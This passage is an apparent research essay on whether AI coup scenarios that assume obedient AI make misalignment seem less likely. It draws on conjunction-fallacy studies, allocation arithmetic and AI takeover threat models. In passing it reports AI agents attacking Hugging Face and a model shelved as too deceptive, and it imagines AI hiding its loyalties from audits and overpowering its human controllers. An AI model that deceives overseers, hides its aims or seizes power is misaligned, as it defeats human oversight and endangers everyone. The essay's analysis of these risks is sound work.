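It is harder to say whether training AI to refuse would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* agreed that value-aligned AI would stop a small group from seizing power, but thought the AI might seize power itself, since it couldn't otherwise enforce its values in a world where many people disagree. Another participant saw refusal as an extension of how AI is already trained not to help with bombs, but conceded that it becomes riskier as AI grows more capable. A system that has to resist clever attempts to misuse it needs to understand more deeply what people value, and developers don't yet know how to teach that reliably.

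A narrower proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it wouldn't require AI to police anyone. One participant suggested that instead of keeping unrestricted internal models, companies could make one when testers needed it and delete it afterwards.

Centralisation is still the clearest trade-off. Davidson says that people worried about coups should hesitate to oppose a single project, and that people worried about misalignment should hesitate to push for one. The choice turns on d. Suppose a merger raised the chance of human takeover by ten percentage points and lowered the chance of AI takeover by three. It would change the expected loss by

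0.10 × d − 0.03,

so it would be worthwhile only if d was below 0.3. Someone who accepts Davidson's view of human rulers should reject this merger, while someone who puts d at a tenth should support it. The design of the project could change both figures, and *AI-Enabled Coups* includes a section on coup-proof plans for a centralised one.

Some measures that leaders might present as protection would make both dangers worse. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader imagined politicians responding to the threat by putting their allies in charge of AI companies or by racing China even harder. Another called this just "doing a coup before someone else does". According to a third comment, only one small group can win that way and its members may betray one another, so nearly everyone would do better by cooperating to prevent any coup. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders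 would see this, because both superpowers had spent the Cold War installing and supporting dictators of dubious loyalty.

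## Does the assumption make misalignment look less likely or less central?

Work on coups could lower the risk of AI takeover, through audits and better security, and still mislead people about that risk. Someone who reads many stories about obedient AI might come to believe that researchers will probably solve alignment. Or she might keep her old estimate but treat misalignment as one problem among eight or nine, and give it less time and money. Only the first change is a mistake about the facts, because people who agree on every probability can still have different priorities.

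### From "if aligned" to "aligned"

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers solve alignment, and a 10% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator if they do. The chance that both happen is then 3%. But if a friend asks her for that number, she may well say 10%, because it is easier to picture a world with aligned AI and ask how easily an executive could seize power there. She would be assuming that alignment is solved, even though she still thinks it has only a 30% chance.

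In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people make errors of this sort when they judge detailed forecasts. In 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in the following year. They gave half the students an outcome on its own, and the other half the same outcome with a possible cause. They then repeated the experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The table gives three of the comparisons. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers don't distort much.

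| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

No figure in the last column should be higher than the one beside it, because a flood caused by an earthquake is also a flood. The forecasters, who judged the diplomatic break, gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one, although many of them used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the higher conditional estimate then raises their answer. The reader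 made this mistake with her friend's question.

A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, the two psychologists described a secretive importer under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might find. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict, compared with 50% when the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Stories about coups usually supply motives too. Nathan Reeves fears what the Pentagon will do with his technology, and Kastner's chief executive wants to cure cancer.

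Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios favour the success of a plan over its failure, because a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. The Reeves story has six main events. If each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story would have a chance of

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%,

and the plot would fail nearly three times in four. An AI system with aims of its own is one of the many ways it could fail. A writer who assumes obedience removes that one before the story starts.

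Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, applied these experiments to futurists in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* and asked readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. He wasn't writing about coups, but his warning about detailed predictions applies equally to stories of coups and of AI takeover. *AI 2027* has more detail than most of the coup literature, and someone who read its race ending before Kastner's scenario might start with an inflated estimate of the likelihood of AI takeover.

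### Treating a premise as true

A different group of experiments bears on whether the reader's 30% would itself drift upwards. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Students who were also asked to explain the imagined result answered no differently from those who only imagined it, so ease of imagining seemed to be enough to produce the effect.

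In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed a broader account. People who have to explain or imagine something temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they represent the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it, in ways that count against the alternatives. Koehler concludes that any task which makes people treat a hypothesis as if it were true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Later researchers have accepted the basic finding, and Edward Hirt and a co-author write that merely specifying a future outcome for people to consider makes it seem more likely to them.

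If Koehler is right, the obedience assumption looks like a clear example of the effect Koehler describes. Readers can make sense of each event in Kastner's plot only by accepting that Agent-5 is loyal to the chief executive. When the rivals' audit finds nothing, readers take this as a sign that Agent-5 has hidden its loyalty well. The result would fit equally well with an Agent-5 that was loyal to nobody, but readers have no reason to think of that while absorbed in the story.

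Tešić and Hahn, who study how explanations affect belief, note that people are also more willing to believe simple explanations. A coup by one ambitious man with obedient AI is simpler than a coup in which nobody knows the AI's goals, so assuming obedience may make the story more believable as well as easier to write.

In his second experiment, Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine that the previous season's champion football team would have a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. Imagining something evidently doesn't raise every related estimate, so a reader who spends an hour imagining a dictatorship might think dictatorship more likely without changing her view of alignment, which was only part of the background.

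Applying these findings to AI scenarios is an inference. The students were judging elections, football and floods, and few of them had a considered theory about those subjects, whereas many people who read about AI coups have argued about alignment for years. Two studies of opinions about AI are more relevant, though neither tests the assumption itself.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out the case for worrying about alignment, and another was Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which the survey's designers chose for its vivid near-future scenario. The last, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that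 mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Because the texts were randomly assigned, the survey can test how reading them affects experts' views. But the texts differ in author, argument and style as well as vividness, so the survey can't show whether a difference between the groups came from what a text assumed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose by six percentage points. Most people didn't change their estimates, but 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Among those who already knew the subject well, 22% raised their estimates, compared with 39% of those with moderate knowledge, though the two groups started with similar estimates. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of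 the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question again among worried people.

The Harvard result still suggests which readers a misleading scenario would influence most. Specialists who debate these papers online would probably change their views little, but an official or journalist who first encountered the subject in a story about a loyal robot army might change theirs a good deal. The direction of that change is less clear, because readers would also learn from such a story that AI could capture a country, and some may conclude that AI is frightening whoever controls it.

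A cheap survey experiment could directly test whether the assumption makes misalignment look less likely. One group would read a scenario in which the AI is loyal, a second would read the same scenario except that the AI is only pretending to be loyal, and a third would read something unrelated. All three groups would then be asked how likely researchers are to solve alignment.

### What survives in a summary

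Writers who use the assumption can reply that they state it openly, as Kastner does before his story begins. This answers any charge of concealment and lets careful readers judge for themselves how likely the premise is and discount the scenario accordingly.

It is a weaker answer to Koehler. The students who imagined a Carter victory knew that the election hadn't happened, but afterwards they still thought he was more likely to win. Telling people that something is hypothetical doesn't seem to prevent this effect, although a reminder when they form an estimate might help more than a warning ten pages earlier.

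A stated assumption also helps only those who see it, and many people see only a summary. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one reader complained about the number of long reports appearing on specially built websites and said he couldn't read them all. Another said that people intend to read Stanford's annual AI report but end up seeing a few of its graphs in the press.

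*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover first among its grand challenges, but its abstract leaves takeover out. The abstract names new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space, and digital beings, then says that preparing for advanced AI is "not just about" alignment. Each sentence is accurate, but someone who reads only the abstract could conclude that the paper treats alignment as a problem other people have already covered.

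The forum post that announced *AI-Enabled Coups* summarises the danger in three steps, the second of which is that a small group controls superhuman AI. The full report discusses the possibility that the group might only believe it has control, but the post leaves this out. The omission matters less than it would for Kastner, because the report's argument doesn't require alignment. But a reader who sees the word "controlled" will probably imagine AI that obeys.

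Numbers are the easiest claims to repeat without their conditions. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a repeat of Davidson's interview with the Future of Life Institute, opens with an "estimated 10% likelihood over the next 30 years". The introduction doesn't name a country or mention whether the figure depends on alignment. The introduction to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) does better, because it begins with the usual concern about misalignment and presents coups as a danger that "could be comparably important".

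These examples show that writers can drop the condition in their own summaries, before any journalist reports on the work, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

### Reasons to study coups anyway

The objection that the assumption makes misalignment look less central would remain even if everybody quoted the conditions perfectly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar respond to it directly by calling coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected", so that an extra person may achieve more by working on coups. The essay *Alignment is not all you need* similarly argues that discussions across the field of AI risk dwell on malfunction, misuse and misalignment, and often miss the race between developers, the permanent advantage that a first mover could gain, and the loss of bargaining power when AI produces all the wealth.

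Davidson and his co-authors don't say in their announcement how many people or how much money each problem has. It is possible to work out how large the gap would have to be. Suppose the two problems are equally easy to make progress on, and each new worker adds less than the one before, so that

value of one more worker = (probability × harm) ÷ number already working.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on alignment and 10 on coups. If AI takeover and coups are equally likely but a coup does a tenth of the harm, one more person does three times as much good by working on coups (0.1 ÷ 10 against 1 ÷ 300). Under this formula, the best division of the 310 people is in proportion to probability times harm, which puts about 28 on coups. The neglect argument therefore justifies moving about 18 people from alignment to coups. If coups are as harmful as AI takeover, which is roughly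 Davidson's view, it justifies moving 145.

Someone who thinks AI takeover is 90% likely and a coup 1% likely, and that the two would be equally harmful, would use the same calculation to assign three or four people to coups, fewer than the ten already working on them. So neglect is a good reason for people with moderate views about alignment to study coups, at least until enough others have joined them, but we shouldn't expect it to persuade a committed pessimist.

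A further defence is that people who disagree about alignment can still accept the conclusions. A general who thinks scheming AI is science fiction may still believe that an officer or a contractor could tamper with a weapon. He can support audits for hidden loyalties for that reason alone, and the same audits might uncover an AI system with aims of its own. Such agreement may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that nearly every American might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but that this will change as the likely winners emerge. A reader of their paper called such measures "no duh" agreements and thought governments should adopt them quickly.

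Davidson and his co-authors also hope to persuade people who would otherwise do nothing. If the risk of AI takeover doesn't convince governments to slow AI down, perhaps because the evidence of misalignment isn't strong, the risk of coups might, and that could achieve many of the same goals. One commenter thought this argument would be easy to pitch to governments, and another expected the public to grasp it more readily than misalignment.

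The second commenter doubted the diagnosis, though. They thought most people who oppose a pause don't believe AI will become so capable, and so have no more reason to fear a robot coup than a robot rebellion. They expected the argument to appeal more to governments outside the leading country, all of which should want to prevent AI that could put the world at that country's mercy. They would perhaps accept control by the United Nations, and were surprised that the UN wasn't building AI itself.

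The case for persuasion also depended on the evidence available when Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025. Since then, hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has shelved a model that was too deceptive to release. Governments now have a much better reason to worry about misalignment than they did then.

Winning a slowdown by warning only about coups is risky. A government that fears only coups can satisfy itself by dividing command of its robots among several officers and buying the robots from three suppliers. It could then return to full speed with AI that nobody knows how to align. Anyone who cares about both dangers would eventually have to raise misalignment with officials who might wonder why they hadn't heard about it before.

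Davidson and his co-authors' last defence is that work on each subject helps with the other. They suggest playing through detailed coup scenarios to make the theory of AI takeover more concrete. Historians and political scientists have written a lot about how people seize governments and which institutions fail to stop them, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI system try. A misaligned system trying to get the White House surrounded would face much the same guards, courts and rival units as Nathan Reeves. On this view, studying coups also helps us understand what an AI with bad aims would do, but it doesn't help prevent an AI from having those aims.

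### If nobody can control it

The forum reader who put the chance of AI takeover at about 90% saw no proof that humans could control superintelligence at all. For someone with this view, debating who should control AI is pointless if the AI would overpower anyone who tried, and harmful if the debate makes people want such an AI.

The first half of this complaint goes too far when applied to *AI-Enabled Coups*, since a plotter with deceptive AI could still overthrow a government before losing control of it to the AI. It is fairer when applied to work that also examines what a ruler would do, or what effect a treaty would have, over the following centuries.

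The second half concerns incentives, and a small example shows how much they depend on the premise. Two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and each values only winning with AI that obeys it. A country has a 50% chance of winning if it proceeds carefully and a 70% chance if it cuts corners, but cutting corners makes its AI 20 percentage points less likely to obey.

| Chance of obedience if careful | Value of care | Value of cutting corners |
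|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

A leader who thinks careful work would probably produce obedient AI has a slight reason to cut corners, while a leader who doubts it has a clear reason to be careful, even though both think cutting corners lowers the chance of obedience by 20 percentage points. A leader who assumes the AI will be obedient whatever he does compares 0.5 with 0.7 and races without hesitation. The assumption could therefore be dangerous if a national security council adopted it, even though it is harmless in a seminar.

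One commenter on the coup report wrote that such coups are "a feature, not a bug", because gaining that kind of power is the main reason for developing AI. That is too cynical about most developers, but a convincing account of how one person could rule a country will reach some people who would like to. Coup researchers can answer that ambitious leaders will think of the idea anyway, and that the public needs to hear about it from someone who wants to stop them. This is a persuasive defense of publishing the general idea, but a less persuasive one for publishing a detailed plot.

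The charge of diversion is harder to settle, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, has made points that support each side. In one forum comment he complains that people worried about AI have latched onto aligning it with human values or intentions as the solution, and that few of them think even a few steps ahead to "what if we succeeded". His complaint is a strong argument for the work of Carlsmith, MacAskill and Davidson.

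In other comments, Dai was alarmed at how few philosophers work on alignment. Amanda Askell was the only one he knew of who worked in the field or closely with its researchers. When someone mentioned MacAskill and Carlsmith, he replied that, as far as he knew, neither worked on alignment itself full time or close to it, and that the total effort was plainly inadequate. He compared AI companies' alignment teams to people building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

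This is one person's impression and not a count, but it does identify the people whose choices matter most. Alignment loses nothing if a political scientist who would otherwise study ordinary coups turns to coups with AI, but it does lose if a philosopher or programmer who could have worked on alignment does the same. Dai applies the same test to another philosopher who had taken up empirical work on AI, and asks whether somebody without philosophical training would soon have done that work instead.

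Dai doesn't conclude that everyone should drop other subjects for technical alignment. One of his main worries would remain even if AI were obedient. He expects fast progress to raise urgent philosophical questions about how to use new technology, and AI to produce more arguments about them than any human can read. People will be tempted to let AI decide, or will decide badly themselves. Even with AI that accepts human correction, he considers it "enormously risky" to go through the AI transition before anyone understands how to reach correct answers in philosophy. He sees this as a reason to pause AI in addition to the fear of misalignment.

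His argument shows that people can assume obedience without dismissing misalignment. A pessimist about alignment can also argue that "even if you are right that AI will obey, you should still slow down", which lets her make her case to people who reject her view of alignment. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz has pointed out that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to disobey anyone, and he has also written at length about signs of misalignment in new models.

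In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Moorhouse interviewed Dai about this worry and about what Dai calls "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed. Dai now thinks philosophers should begin by making such problems understandable to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Studies that assume obedient AI have arguably done this for coups. Whether they have also drawn researchers away from alignment depends on where the new recruits came from, which the organisations that hire them could easily find out and publish.

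### Putting the premise beside the result

Writers could avoid much of this by giving the probability of the premise alongside each conditional result, and by expressing it as a count of imagined futures. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make far fewer errors about combined events when they think in counts of cases instead of probabilities. The example below uses invented numbers to show how someone might report their beliefs about 1,000 futures. "Lasting human takeover" means that the ruler never loses power to AI.

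| | Futures | AI takeover | Lasting human takeover | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | 400 | 0 | 40 | 360 |
| Alignment not solved | 600 | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 650 |

The chance of a lasting human takeover is 10% if researchers solve alignment (40 ÷ 400), about 7% if humanity avoids AI takeover (50 ÷ 700), and 5% overall. All three figures express the same opinion, and a headline could use any of them. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2% to 20% is conditional on humanity avoiding AI takeover, but readers can easily mistake it for either of the other two kinds of figure.

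A reader who disagrees about the odds of solving alignment can also recalculate the table. If she thinks researchers will solve it in only 100 of the 1,000 futures and accepts the other rates, she gets 10 lasting human takeovers in those 100 and 15 in the remaining 900, or 2.5% overall. AI takeovers rise to 450.

An estimate that assumes alignment is solved should include that condition wherever it appears, including the abstract, the graph and the podcast description. "A 10% chance if alignment is solved, which we think is 40% likely" is clumsy, but it fits in one sentence, so a journalist who copies it will also copy the condition. An abstract that lists grand challenges could also mention AI takeover.

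Scenario writers could also give a story two endings, as *AI 2027* does. Koehler thinks that treating a hypothesis as true raises confidence in it at the expense of the alternatives, so the obvious remedy is to make people spend time on an alternative. Psychologists have experimented with asking people to explain several outcomes instead of one. A version of Kastner's story could follow the chief executive up to his triumph, then offer one ending in which Agent-5 keeps serving him and another in which it no longer needs him.

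To answer the charge that the assumption makes misalignment look less central, authors would have to say how much effort they are asking for and from whom. "More people should work on this" could mean 18 people out of 310, or 145. They could also mark which recommendations would still be worth following if AI turned out to be misaligned, so that readers who are pessimistic about alignment could support those and ignore the rest.

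Would-be rulers read these reports too, and the table can be used to show them their own risk. Suppose that 30 of its 300 AI takeovers begin with a successful coup. Then 80 plotters seize power in all, and 30 of them later lose it to their own AI systems. Reporting only the 10% leaves out this risk to the plotters.
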